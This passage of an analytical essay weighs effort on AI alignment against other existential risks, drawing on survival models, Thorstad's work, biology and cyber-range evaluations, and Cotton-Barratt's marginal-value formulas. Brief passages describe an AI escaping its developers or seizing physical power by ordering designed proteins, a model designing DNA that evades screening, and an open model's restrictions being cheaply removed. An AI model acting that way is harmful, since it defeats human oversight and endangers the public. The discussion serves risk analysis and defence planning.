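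GiveWell's *Differential technological development* (2015), which sets out early thinking at its Open Philanthropy Project, raises a similar doubt, suggesting that biological weapons might pose much smaller risks after advanced AI, but that nuclear and other advanced weapons could still do great damage. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Bostrom was more hopeful. He thought a superintelligence could probably develop weapons that could safely disarm a nuclear power. But a government that saw this coming would have a reason to use its warheads before losing them. The claim that Friendly AI ends the other risks therefore seems plausible for disease, but much less certain for war unless one AI is far ahead of all the others.

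Even if the claim is true, it supports the case for AI work less than it seems to. If the safe future has value V, the expected value of the future is (1 − a)(1 − b)V, so V multiplies the gain from cutting b just as much as the gain from cutting a. A biosecurity researcher who prevents a pandemic next year preserves the chance of reaching the same safe future.

The other work that loses value is work whose benefits would mostly come after AI arrives, such as a treaty meant to keep the peace in the 2090s. The claim is also a reason to develop Friendly AI sooner, but an alignment group whose research does not change when AI arrives cannot count earlier arrival as a benefit of its work.

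### Which technology should come first

Bostrom used the claim to argue that superintelligence should arrive before molecular nanotechnology. If superintelligence went well, humanity would then face only one of the two dangers without its help. He had already argued in 2002 that superintelligence would speed up nanotechnology enough to shorten the time between the first dangerous self-copying machines and an adequate defence against them.

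Yudkowsky reached the same preference by considering whether each technology would help people cope with the other. He expected Friendly AI to help a great deal with nanotechnology, whereas nanotechnology could provide huge computers that made AI easier to build but no easier to make Friendly. He also doubted the usual plan of developing nanotechnology's shields before its weapons, because attack tends to need less sophistication than defence. Guns came centuries before bulletproof vests, and there is still no shield against a nuclear explosion.

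This argument is sound if AI is equally dangerous whenever it comes. But Bostrom's advice was to build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", and care takes time. Let n be the risk from nanotechnology, a the risk from AI if it comes first, and a′ the risk from AI if it comes afterwards. Humanity survives with probability 1 − a if AI comes first and (1 − n)(1 − a′) if nanotechnology does. AI should come first only if

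n > (a − a′)/(1 − a′).

McAleese guesses that, with alignment progress, the risk from AI would be 30% after 20 years and 20% after 30. If AI could arrive in either year 20 or year 30, with nanotechnology arriving in between, it would be better for AI to come first only if the risk from nanotechnology, n, is above 12.5%. Ord's figures for unforeseen and other human-made dangers, which would include nanotechnology, total about 5%. On these guesses, ten more years of alignment research are worth more than having AI arrive before nanotechnology.

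GiveWell's post considers a similar trade-off using the 2008 Oxford conference's median estimate of a 19% chance of extinction by 2100, and attributes 5 points of that to AI. Spreading the other 14 points evenly over 2015 to 2100 gives about 0.16 points a year. Bringing AI forward by a year is then worthwhile unless it raises the risk from AI by more than 0.16 points, or about 3.3% of the original 5 points. If another 20 years of safety research would halve the risk from AI, each year of research lost adds 0.125 points, so hurrying is slightly safer. If each lost year instead added a full point, as McAleese guesses, hurrying would be more dangerous.

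The answer also depends on how large the risk from AI is compared with the others. One commenter, Brian Tomasik, estimated that it was close to ten times all the other risks combined. At that ratio, speeding AI up by a year does harm if it raises the risk from AI by more than 0.12% of its original size. Tomasik concluded that, under the model, speeding AI up was still a bad idea.

GiveWell lists several limits to this model, the most important here being that it spreads the other risks evenly over time. If AI would arrive in 2050 anyway and atom-by-atom manufacturing in 2060, bringing AI forward to 2045 would not reduce the risk from that manufacturing, because AI was already going to come first. Nobody has yet built the kind of nanotechnology that worried Bostrom and Yudkowsky, so people who expect AI soon should expect it to arrive before nanotechnology, as the two preferred, without any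 effort to change the order.

Both men also named technologies that might be worth having before AI. Bostrom's exception was uploading, or copying a human brain into a computer. Nanotechnology would make uploading much easier, so someone who thinks superintelligence would be safer if it grew out of an uploaded human might want nanotechnology first. Yudkowsky thought that making humans more intelligent would help with both Friendly AI and other technologies. He considered working on this himself but decided it would probably come too late. He compared enhancing humans to enlarging a bird to the size of a 747 instead of building the aircraft.

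It is also hard for a small organisation to change the order. Yudkowsky pointed out that one group can speed up a technology, while slowing one down takes a majority and stopping it usually takes everybody. An organisation like the Institute could realistically speed up alignment research but had little chance of slowing nanotechnology or weapons research. Speeding up AI in general would have left less time for alignment research, which was the Institute's purpose.

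### The argument that nobody can avoid AI

Bostrom thought that if superintelligence is feasible, somebody will probably build it sooner or later, so humanity will have to take that risk eventually. Vladimir Nesov, a contributor to LessWrong, argued from this that AI should have priority. He thought humanity might get past the other risks by luck, for example because nobody happens to start a nuclear war, but would not get a Friendly AI by luck. If nobody solves that problem, he thought, solving all the others achieves almost nothing. He did not claim that AI was the most probable way for humanity to end.

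Another commenter replied that the reverse is also true, because all the work on Friendly AI will have been useless if a different catastrophe strikes first.

Both points are consistent with the survival product, since P is zero if either a or b is 100%. But neither kind of work takes priority until somebody estimates the two risks. Nesov's argument requires that a be close to 100% if nobody works on alignment, and that alignment work can reduce it. Showing that humanity has to go through the transition is not enough, because an unavoidable transition could still be fairly safe. The other commenter's reply requires b to be large, and 1.5% over 20 years is not. The reply is therefore weak if AI is near, but stronger if AI is a century or more away.

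Another disagreement was about who would have to solve the problem, and when. One commenter argued that anyone working today should count a stable and benevolent world government as almost a complete success, because it could take its time over Friendly AI or approach AI gradually by making people more intelligent. Nesov thought that stopping everyone else from developing AI in the meantime would take an unrealistic world dictatorship. The commenter answered that a hundred years would be enough time for reliable lie detectors, more democracy, wider unions like the European Union, and emulation of whole human brains.

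Nesov then accepted brain emulation and enhanced intelligence as viable routes, having changed his mind about how bad it would be if human values drifted along the way. He still thought that emulation was at least decades away, and probably more than a century, and that few people would listen to proposals for governing something so remote. He also thought the theory of Friendly AI might be simple enough for ordinary humans to find, and that even partial success could persuade academics that the danger was real.

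By this stage, Nesov was comparing how much good each kind of work could do now. This is a better argument than the claim that nobody can avoid AI, because an organisation can know that someone must eventually solve a problem without knowing whether its next researcher should start on it today.

### What survival is worth if the danger never falls

All of these arguments assume that surviving the next few decades is enormously valuable. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, shows how much that value depends on what happens later. His simplest model again has a constant value v and a constant extinction risk r per century. Suppose somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves the risk in every later century unchanged.

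The chance of extinction this century falls by fr. Anyone who survives the century gets its value v plus the expected value of all the centuries after it, v(1 − r)/r, and these add up to v/r. The cut is therefore worth

fr × v/r = fv.

Halving this century's risk r is worth half a century (0.5v) whether r is 20% or 2%. When the risk is higher, there is more of it to remove, but humanity will probably die out soon afterwards anyway, and the two effects balance exactly. Even removing this century's risk completely is worth only one century. If the work instead removes a fixed number of percentage points, it is worth less when the risk is high. A cut of 0.1 percentage points is worth 0.5v if r is 0.2%, but only 0.005v if r is 20%.

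Thorstad then changes the assumptions to see whether the value becomes astronomical. If the value of each century grows with the square of its number, cutting a 20% risk by 10% is still worth only 4.5v. If all centuries are instead equally valuable, even removing 90% of the risk in every century forever is worth only 45v.

The value becomes very large if the danger is high now and soon falls a long way. Suppose there are N dangerous centuries, including this one, with risk r, and that the risk then drops permanently to s. The cut in this century's risk is worth

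fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + fr(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ · v(1 − s)/s.

The first part is always less than v, and nearly all the value comes from the second part, the improved chance of reaching the safe period. The table shows what a 10% cut is worth if the risk during the dangerous period is 20% a century. The figures for 2, 10 and 20 dangerous centuries are Thorstad's, and the figures for one century come from the same formula.

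| Later risk per century | 1 dangerous century | 2 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2v | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 20v | 16v | 2.8v | 0.4v |
| 0.01% | 200v | 160v | 26.9v | 3v |

(Thorstad's text attaches the 160v to a later risk of 0.1%, but his formula and his own table put it at 0.01%.)

Thorstad doubts that the danger will fall so far or so soon. People usually say that risk is high because technology has become so destructive, and later technology should be more destructive still. He considers three reasons why safety might nevertheless improve:

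- **Humanity may become wiser.** Thorstad finds this too vague, and tests one version of it. If a country with 5% of the world's people united with everyone else, its government would have twenty times as many people to protect, so existential risk would become at most twenty times as important to it. He thinks the argument needs a far larger change.
- **Richer societies may buy more safety.** Leopold Aschenbrenner built an economic model in which this eventually drives risk towards zero. Thorstad thinks it is the best of the three arguments, but objects that in the model consumption causes the risk, while the main worries come from new technology. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since a system that deflects asteroids away from the Earth could deflect them towards it.
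- **People may settle other planets.** This would help against asteroids and volcanoes, but natural risks are a tiny part of Ord's total. A hostile superintelligence that had taken over the Earth would hardly stop at Mars.

In a footnote, Thorstad sets aside a fourth reason, that AI may end the dangerous period, perhaps by putting civilisation under a single entity that can manage the risks. He says it raises questions too difficult to cover in a paper. But Bostrom and Yudkowsky relied on this reason, and it fits the table's most favourable column, since AI could arrive and end the danger within this century. Thorstad's doubts about wisdom, wealth and space settlement do not apply to it, but the doubts about rival AIs and nuclear weapons weaken it, because even a 1% risk remaining in every later century would reduce the value of the cut from 20v to 2v.

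*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thought it overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of lasting a billion years. If we are unsure, the futures in which risk falls account for most of the expected value. For example, someone who gives only a 5% chance to a single dangerous century followed by a 0.1% risk per century, and otherwise expects a constant 20%, should value the 10% cut at about 1.1v, which is eleven times its value without the 5% chance but hardly astronomical.

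The critique also argues that a constant risk might be much lower than Thorstad's pessimists suppose. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng suggested that a commonly used figure of 0.1% a year was at least ten times too high. A lower constant risk makes each percentage point removed more valuable, but cutting the risk by a given fraction is still worth fv. People who accept the lower figure also can no longer say the present danger is unusually great. The uncertainty argument is more useful to someone who thinks the danger is great now.

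*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) applies the same idea to work on a single risk. Thorstad reworks Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie's estimate for spending $250 billion to reduce the risk from biological catastrophes by 1%. One of their three methods, which assumed that nothing else would end humanity for a million years, gave a cost of $31 to $1,600 per year of life saved. If the total risk is instead 20% a century, Thorstad finds that the cost rises to between $12,500 and $625,000. If the money reduces biological risk only in this century, it rises to between $60,000 and $3.1 million. He puts the best global health programmes at about $100 per year of life.

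If the danger from AI comes only once, it has a much smaller effect on the value of biosecurity. Suppose AI carries a 10% risk this century and every later century carries 0.1%. Cutting the other risks by one percentage point this century is then worth 0.01 × 0.9 × 1,000v, or 9v. If total risk instead stayed at 10% in every century, the same cut would be worth 0.01 × v/0.1, or 0.1v, 90 times less. The value of a one-point cut in the risk from AI would fall in nearly the same proportion, from about 10v to 0.1v.

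Thorstad's model is therefore more useful for deciding whether to work on existential risk at all than for deciding how to divide the effort. Biosecurity and alignment researchers who justify their work by the value of the distant future both rely on something ending the danger. If only AI is likely to end it, both justifications depend on AI going well.

### How wars and disasters change the danger from AI

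The survival product also assumes that a and b are independent, but a war or a disaster that humanity survives could change how people build AI. GiveWell suggests that developers are more likely to put safety before speed while the world is fairly stable and peaceful. In a less stable world, they might have stronger reasons to deploy advanced AI quickly.

Preventing a war could reduce existential risk even if the war had no chance of killing everyone, because the war could raise the risk from AI for the survivors. The superforecasters put a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 4% and extinction from nuclear war at 0.074%. Suppose every such catastrophe came before AI and raised the risk from AI by ten percentage points among the survivors. Nuclear war would then add about 0.4 points to the risk from AI, more than five times its direct contribution to extinction. The ten points are only an illustration,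 and nobody in this debate has a good estimate of the real figure.

The effect could also go the other way. A war that destroyed computer factories could delay AI by decades, and if enough researchers survived, they would have longer to work on alignment. A disaster might also delay AI so long that other risks become the main danger. One LessWrong commenter feared that the world would run short of cheap energy before anyone built a superintelligence, and that some other catastrophe would become inevitable before anyone could build one. Others replied that coal, nuclear fission and solar power could keep technology going. These arguments, like those about the recovery of industrial society after a collapse, are too tentative to support a numerical estimate.

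Some work could reduce both dangers directly. Bostrom thought that peace and international cooperation would help in almost any scenario, and governments that cooperate may be less likely to fight or to race each other to build AI. This matters most to people who are very pessimistic about AI. If a is 90%, a diplomatic project that cuts b by one percentage point adds only 0.1 points to the chance of survival. If the same project also cuts a by a tenth of a point, it adds almost another 0.1 points, so about half of its value comes from its effect on AI.

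## Whether AI progress makes the other risks larger

On Ord's figures, the other existential risks add up to only about 0.4% over five years, assuming a constant yearly hazard. People who expect advanced AI within that time therefore often feel able to leave those risks to others. But Bostrom suggested that systems just short of advanced AI might raise the hazard. If they do, the last few years before advanced AI arrives would be the most dangerous.

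Suppose the hazard starts at Ord's 0.077% a year and doubles every year. The total risk over five years is then about 2.4%, which is more than thirty years at the constant rate would produce, and about half of it falls in the fifth year. The doubling is invented, but the example shows that a short wait is safe only if the hazard stays low.

A short wait would still have some advantage. If the danger at any moment depends only on how capable AI is, getting from today's systems to advanced AI in five years instead of ten halves the time spent at each level of capability, and so halves the accumulated danger. But people would also have half as long to build defences.

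### Biology

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that leading models far surpass PhD-level experts on its biology questions, but that knowledge alone falls far short of the help a trained researcher gives in the laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how much large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, help beginners do laboratory work by hand.

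The study's 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had very little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025 they worked alone on five tasks that model how a scientist produces a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that causes no disease. About half of them, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The rest had only the internet. Nobody taught either group any laboratory methods.

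Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model after the fact, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no effect.

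The tasks proved much harder than the researchers had expected, so the trial was too small, with only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of completing the core tasks. Participants also struggled to use the models well, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single LLM. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and they warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn many beginners into competent virologists. Companies have replaced those models several times since, and the trial is weak evidence about the newer ones.

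The result surprised most forecasters. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to predict it. The median forecast was 12% success without AI and 27% with it, and the virologists were furthest off. The forecasters also estimated the chance that in 2028 people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak that killed at least 100,000 or did $1 trillion of damage. Among the 65 who answered again after hearing the result, the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They thought the risk would roughly double if a future trial showed AI raising success from 5% to 25%.

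Participants in an earlier survey forecast a much steeper rise. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a written test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most participants did not expect AI to do this before 2030, but the institute found that OpenAI's o3 model already could by April 2025.

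Taken literally, this means the hazard was already five times the baseline. But o3 was one of the models that Hong and colleagues gave their beginners, who gained little from it. The forecasters Parry and colleagues surveyed later that year also still put the risk at 0.3%. The experts in the first survey probably put too much weight on a written test. They were right that AI could raise the risk, but badly wrong about how soon models would pass the test.

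*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates a similar rise from historical cases and expert judgment. If AI enabled another 10% of science and engineering undergraduates to make a pathogen as complex as influenza, and also significantly helped with planning an attack, the yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone terrorist might rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. The paper puts the expected toll at about 10,000 deaths a year, which implies roughly two million deaths per epidemic, far short of human extinction.

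These forecasts are about epidemics far smaller than an existential catastrophe. AI that helps beginners would mostly add attacks with known pathogens. The chance of a pandemic that kills nearly everyone probably depends more on whether AI can help skilled and well-funded teams make a pathogen worse than any now known, and the trial did not test that.

Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 has some evidence on this. The two are versions of the same model. Fable 5 is public and has filters that block dangerous biology, while only vetted partners can use Mythos 5. Anthropic treats the model as able to help people with basic training make known weapons. It judged that Mythos 5 could not replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop new ones, but called this judgment "much less clear" than for earlier models. It also thinks that without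 safeguards the model can significantly help well-resourced attackers.

The result that most worried Anthropic came from a defensive exercise. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using LLMs, had 16 hours to design a way to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the three pairs with a general microbiologist beat all three pairs with a plant disease specialist. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. All six pairs had the model, so the time saved is the graders' guess, and six pairs are too few to show that specialists have lost their advantage.

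There was also evidence on the other side. Five teams used the model to plan a biological catastrophe, and every plan had critical gaps. The model rarely produced ideas that reviewers thought new, and it often continued with plans after detecting flaws in them. Anthropic was assessing its own product and could not check whether any of the model's biological designs would work. In September, it reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty".

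A rough calculation shows how much this could raise the existential hazard. Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics works out to about 0.034% a year, a little under half of the total for risks other than AI. If AI made these pandemics 1.4 times as likely, the total would rise from 0.077% to 0.09% a year. If it made them five times as likely, the total would be about 0.21%, nearly three times as high. Over five years, that rate adds up to about 1%, still well below Ord's 10% for AI itself. Both multipliers come from studies of outcomes milder than extinction, so the true multiplier could lie outside this range.

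### Cyberattacks

The evidence on computer attacks is stronger, because testers can let a model attack a simulated network and see whether it gets in. A complete attack on The Last Ones, one of AISI's simulated networks, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 this Anthropic model became the first to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It failed on Cooling Tower, a second network that includes the kind of systems that run industrial machinery.

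A month later, a newer version of the same model finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* also estimated that the length of attack tasks that models can complete reliably had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The previous estimate was 8 months, and the newest models were ahead of both trends. Only six of the tasks are longer than eight hours, so the latest figures are uncertain.

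Nobody was defending either network. AISI then built a harder one, Zero Energy, with strong security controls and no planted way in. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical run by the newer model took about 15 hours and cost $168.

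AISI had turned off the models' safeguards and one of the network's usual protections, and no security team was watching for intruders. A mistake in the network's setup also let the models reach protected services more easily than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

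Many real networks of this kind belong to power and water companies. In the NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026), an official warns that Britain faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. This is a forecast, whereas the results on the simulated networks are measurements. Energy companies still depend on old systems that weren't designed to be connected to the internet, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*, and engineers often can't patch them.

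Attacks like these could be catastrophic, but it is hard to see how they would be existential by themselves. A long failure of power and water across a large country could kill many people. But the engineers, most of the equipment and the rest of the world would remain, so attackers would have to keep systems down in nearly every country for years to prevent a recovery. An organisation that counts only permanent losses should therefore care about cyberattacks mainly for their effect on other risks. For example, Anthropic thinks that a determined and highly capable state could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's unfiltered biological abilities, perhaps by stealing the model. Better hacking tools would make such a theft easier.

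### Nuclear war

The case that AI raises the risk of nuclear war consists mostly of arguments about what governments would do. It has no equivalent of the laboratory trial or the simulated networks, and none of the arguments includes a yearly rate.

One worry is that AI will be used in the systems that warn of a nuclear attack and pass on orders. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, points out a precedent for handing such decisions to machines. The Soviet Union designed its Dead Hand system to retaliate automatically if an attack killed the leadership. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported American missiles that did not exist, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided that it was a false alarm. The yearly danger from such errors is roughly the number of serious false alarms per year times the chance that leaders act on one. AI could make false alarms rarer but leaders more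 likely to act on them. Suppose there is one serious false alarm every ten years and a 1% chance that leaders launch because of it. The danger is then 0.1% a year. If AI halved the number of alarms but made leaders three times as likely to act on each one, the danger would rise to 0.15%.

AI might weaken deterrence by making it easier to find the weapons a country would use to strike back after an attack. Submarines and mobile launchers deter an attack because an enemy cannot find them all. AI that searches satellite images and sonar recordings might be able to, but it would have to be extremely good. If a country has ten hidden launchers and its enemy has an independent 50% chance of finding each one, the chance of finding all ten is about 0.1%. At 90% each, it is about 35%. But a government that merely fears its launchers are becoming visible might put them on higher alert or let commanders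 fire sooner, and either would make an accidental war more likely. AI could also help to hide launchers, so it might raise or lower the risk overall.

If timelines are short, rivalry over AI itself seems the most important of these arguments. A government that expects a rival's AI to disarm it has a reason to sabotage the project or strike first, and that reason is strongest just before advanced AI arrives. But the government might prefer to negotiate or steal the technology, and it would have to be much more confident that advanced AI is coming than most governments have been so far. Nobody can reliably estimate how much this rivalry adds to the other risks, but a model that assumes a constant yearly risk omits it entirely.

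Nielsen adds that advanced AI could make nuclear weapons easier to build. He cites Ted Taylor, a leading American weapons designer, who thought that a simple design existed. A shortage of nuclear material has probably stopped people from using such a design. If AI removed that obstacle, a small group could set off a bomb and start a larger war. This is speculation about systems far beyond today's, and advice alone doesn't supply the material.

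### Work that belongs on both sides

An AI-assisted pandemic counts here as one of the other risks because its main cause is a person who wants to do harm. AI makes it more likely, but aligning AI may not prevent it, since an AI that does exactly what its user wants would also help a user who wants a pandemic. Nielsen argues that militaries, open-source groups and criminals will want models without restrictions, and that they can remove the restrictions cheaply. The biologist Kevin Esvelt spent only a few hundred dollars modifying an open model to be far more helpful to somebody seeking a pandemic pathogen.

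The best response may therefore be ordinary biosecurity. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts to imagine that AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. Their median estimate of the yearly risk rose to 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies kept their models closed and protected them against misuse, and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. Together, the two measures removed about nine-tenths of the estimated increase. Although the measures apply to different industries, an organisation that funded work on either would be addressing the same danger.

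Screening also has weaknesses. When Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could design DNA that evades screening, the model's designs for 2 of 10 pathogens got past at least one screening method. Defences such as early detection, protective equipment and clean indoor air work whatever the pathogen is, and do not depend on recognising a dangerous order. They would also protect people from a natural pandemic.

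Some of this work could also help against a hostile AI. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the AI first gains physical power by ordering proteins it has designed, which would be harder if suppliers checked orders carefully. Better computer security would hinder both human thieves and an AI trying to escape its developers. A superintelligence might well find another way, so these measures are more useful against systems that are dangerous but still limited.

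Nielsen goes further and thinks much alignment work increases the danger. His example is training chatbots on human feedback, which began as alignment research and made ChatGPT polite enough to become a very successful product. That success brought more money and talent into the race. He would rather see people strengthen institutions and defences outside the AI companies, though he admits he can't see a complete route to safety that way either. His objection applies strongly to research that makes products easier to sell, but much less to a small outside group working on theory or looking for flaws in existing models, unless companies can use the group's results to improve their products.

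### AI as an aid to defence

The same abilities can also protect people, and AI may lower the overall risk. AISI says that security teams have used recent models to make significant advances in finding weaknesses, and Anthropic at first restricted Mythos 5 to partners who defend critical software. If defenders get a model some months before attackers do, they can fix many of the flaws that attackers would have found. In biology, the pairs in Anthropic's exercise did weeks of work on designing a defence in two days.

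This depends on how quickly people can use what AI finds. Suppose defenders are always a year behind attackers. If the length of task that AI can handle doubles every eight months, the attackers' AI can manage tasks nearly three times as long as those the defenders have prepared for. If it doubles every 4.7 months, the ratio is nearly six. AISI does not offer its trend as a forecast, but the faster AI improves, the further any fixed delay leaves defenders behind. Haigh wants organisations to deal with weaknesses within hours, which a company with old industrial equipment may be unable to do.

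Nielsen thinks the best reply to his argument is that humanity has usually dealt with new dangers as they appeared, and would have AI to help. He expects this to work well in the short term but to fail if dangerous abilities arrive faster than institutions can adapt. It seems most likely to fail in biology. AI may design a vaccine in days, but people still have to test it, manufacture it and deliver it to billions, and an attacker has to do none of this. A defence that needs factories, stockpiles or new laws will help in a fast-moving crisis only if someone started work on it beforehand.

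## What an extra unit of effort buys on each risk

Ord estimates that unaligned AI poses three times as much risk as engineered pandemics, but one more researcher will remove only a small part of either risk. The size of that reduction depends on how hard the problem is and how many other people work on it.

In a LessWrong discussion of brain emulation, Carl Shulman reported that people at the Singularity Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute thought it would probably be safer if emulated human brains arrived before AI built from scratch. He thought it was much less clear that they should speed up emulation. Even if a technology is the most likely route to survival, extra effort may do more good elsewhere. For example, scanning brains might teach people enough neuroscience to build AI first. The theory of safe AI might also need more lead time than rules for managing emulations.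 And early work may help more with a danger that gives little warning, because most people will only prepare for dangers they can see coming.

### Problems of unknown difficulty

Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at the Future of Humanity Institute, worked out what to expect from extra effort on a problem of unknown difficulty. Cotton-Barratt assumes that researchers solve a problem of difficulty D after D units of work and get nothing before that. People can estimate D fairly well for a task like giving every child a laptop, but they may not know it to within a factor of ten for a task like describing human values precisely.

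His proposal is to treat each order of magnitude in the plausible range as equally likely. If the range runs from D₁ to D₂, the chance of success with a total effort of x is

P(x) = ln(x/D₁) / ln(D₂/D₁).

Suppose a problem could take anything from 10 to 10,000 researcher-years to solve. Going from 10 to 20 researcher-years adds ten percentage points to the chance of success, and so does going from 1,000 to 2,000. These returns are logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of effort adds the same amount to the chance of success but takes twice as many extra researcher-years as the doubling before it.

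The value of one more unit is the slope of this curve, 1/(xw), where w = ln(D₂/D₁) and x is all the work that people will have done by the time they need the solution, including work that hasn't started yet. For somebody joining a tiny field that will soon be huge, x is therefore the field's much larger future total. In the example w is about 6.9, so an extra researcher-year adds 0.14 percentage points if the total is 100 years and 0.014 points if the total is 1,000.

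Cotton-Barratt acknowledges that the flat distribution is only an approximation. Real beliefs probably look more like a hump, but he finds that over the middle of the range the flat version is rarely wrong by much more than a factor of two. If people have already spent 100 researcher-years on the example problem without solving it, the low difficulties are ruled out and the next year is worth about 0.22 points instead of 0.14. Starting from a power law instead again makes the value of the next unit proportional to 1/x. Cotton-Barratt later extended the argument from single problems to whole research fields.

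The rule works badly when people know roughly what a job will cost. The cost of stockpiling respirators for essential workers, like that of handing out laptops, is easier to estimate than the cost of solving alignment. Each additional respirator protects about as much as the first until every worker has one. Some of the best biosecurity work may be like this, in which case a larger field would not make the next dollar worth much less.

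### Comparing two risks

In the appendix to his 2015 report, Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, uses the rule to compare an extra unit of work on any two risks, A and B:

v(A)/v(B) = [p(A)/p(B)] × [c(A)/c(B)] × [n(A)/n(B)] ÷ [r(A)/r(B)]

- v is the value of the extra unit.
- p is the probability that humanity will have to face the problem.
- c is a constant for difficulty. It is smaller when the plausible difficulties cover a wider range.
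- n is the relevance of work done now, compared with work done when the danger is close and people understand it better.
- r is the total relevant effort the problem will receive if humanity does have to face it.

The difficulty constant usually matters least. The totals can differ by a factor of hundreds, but the constants differ only by a factor of two when one problem's difficulty could span six orders of magnitude and the other's three.

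Here is an example with invented numbers. Humanity has a 30% chance of facing risk A and a 5% chance of facing risk B. A's difficulty spans six orders of magnitude and B's spans three. Work done today is half as relevant to A as to B. A will receive 20,000 researcher-years in all, and B will receive 2,000. The ratio is then

6 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 10 = 0.15,

so the next researcher does nearly seven times as much good on B, although humanity is six times as likely to face A. If both problems were going to receive the same total effort, the ratio would be 1.5 and she should work on A.

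In this formula, p is the chance that the problem comes up at all, which differs from the risk estimates people usually quote. Ord's 10% for AI already takes a great deal of safety work into account, so using it as p could make AI safety work look much less valuable than it is.

Uncertainty about how much work others will do raises the expected value of extra work. Suppose a problem will receive either 100 or 1,000 researcher-years, with equal probability, and the value of one more year is inversely proportional to the total. The expected value of that year is then proportional to the average of 1/100 and 1/1,000, which is about three times the 1/550 implied by the average total of 550. Most of this value comes from the case where the problem receives only 100 researcher-years.

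The formula also assumes that work done now does not attract more work later. Cotton-Barratt's second model instead assumes that effort grows exponentially and that a 1% boost today keeps the total 1% higher permanently. This model uses the effort so far in place of the eventual total, and the two fields' growth rates in place of the relevance term. If A's field in the invented example has done four times as much work as B's so far, and both grow at the same rate, the ratio is 6 × 0.5 ÷ 4 = 0.75, which makes the choice between the two risks quite close. Cotton-Barratt built both models mainly to compare preparing for early AI with preparing for late AI, and he warns that a different rate of diminishing returns could change the conclusions substantially.

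### Whether neglect is a good reason

Some supporters of the Singularity Institute argued in 2010 that dangers from advanced technology deserved extra effort because so few people were working on them. This argument is strong if returns are logarithmic. If two problems are otherwise alike but one will receive a hundred times as much work, the next researcher does a hundred times as much good on the neglected one.

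Multifoliaterose was not persuaded, since people may neglect a problem because they know that nothing can be done about it. In that case c is close to zero, and the neglect is no reason to work on the problem. Multifoliaterose also thought that every existential risk was getting very little attention, so AI was not unusual in that respect.

Shulman answered that existential risks get most of their attention as a by-product of concern about smaller disasters. Governments pay for research on engineered diseases because such a disease could kill a great many people without coming close to causing extinction. Campaigners against nuclear weapons worry mostly about the casualties of a war, and only a little about a nuclear winter that nobody survives. AI had no similar smaller disaster to attract attention, although military drones were starting to create some interest in machine ethics. He added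 that early AI researchers did very little about risk even when they were confident of succeeding soon.

He gave a longer version two years later, in reply to Wei Dai. Wei Dai's *against “AI risk”* (2012) asked why the Institute talked so much about AI and so little about biotechnology, war and the spread of bad ideas. Shulman replied that he had looked into nuclear winter, biotechnology, nanotechnology, asteroids and other dangers, and had found nothing outside AI as large and as neglected. According to Shulman, Bill Gates thought AI was the bigger existential risk but preferred to work on biology, where he saw more danger of an ordinary catastrophe and a better chance of doing something about it. Small outbreaks also teach people how to prevent large ones. Someone who cares only about extinction should therefore expect the world to spend more on biological risk than they would choose to.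 Shulman thought politics was even more crowded, with people already spending enormous sums on every side.

This is a good answer to half of multifoliaterose's objection. It explains why a field could be empty even though nobody has found the problem hopeless, but it doesn't show that alignment is tractable.

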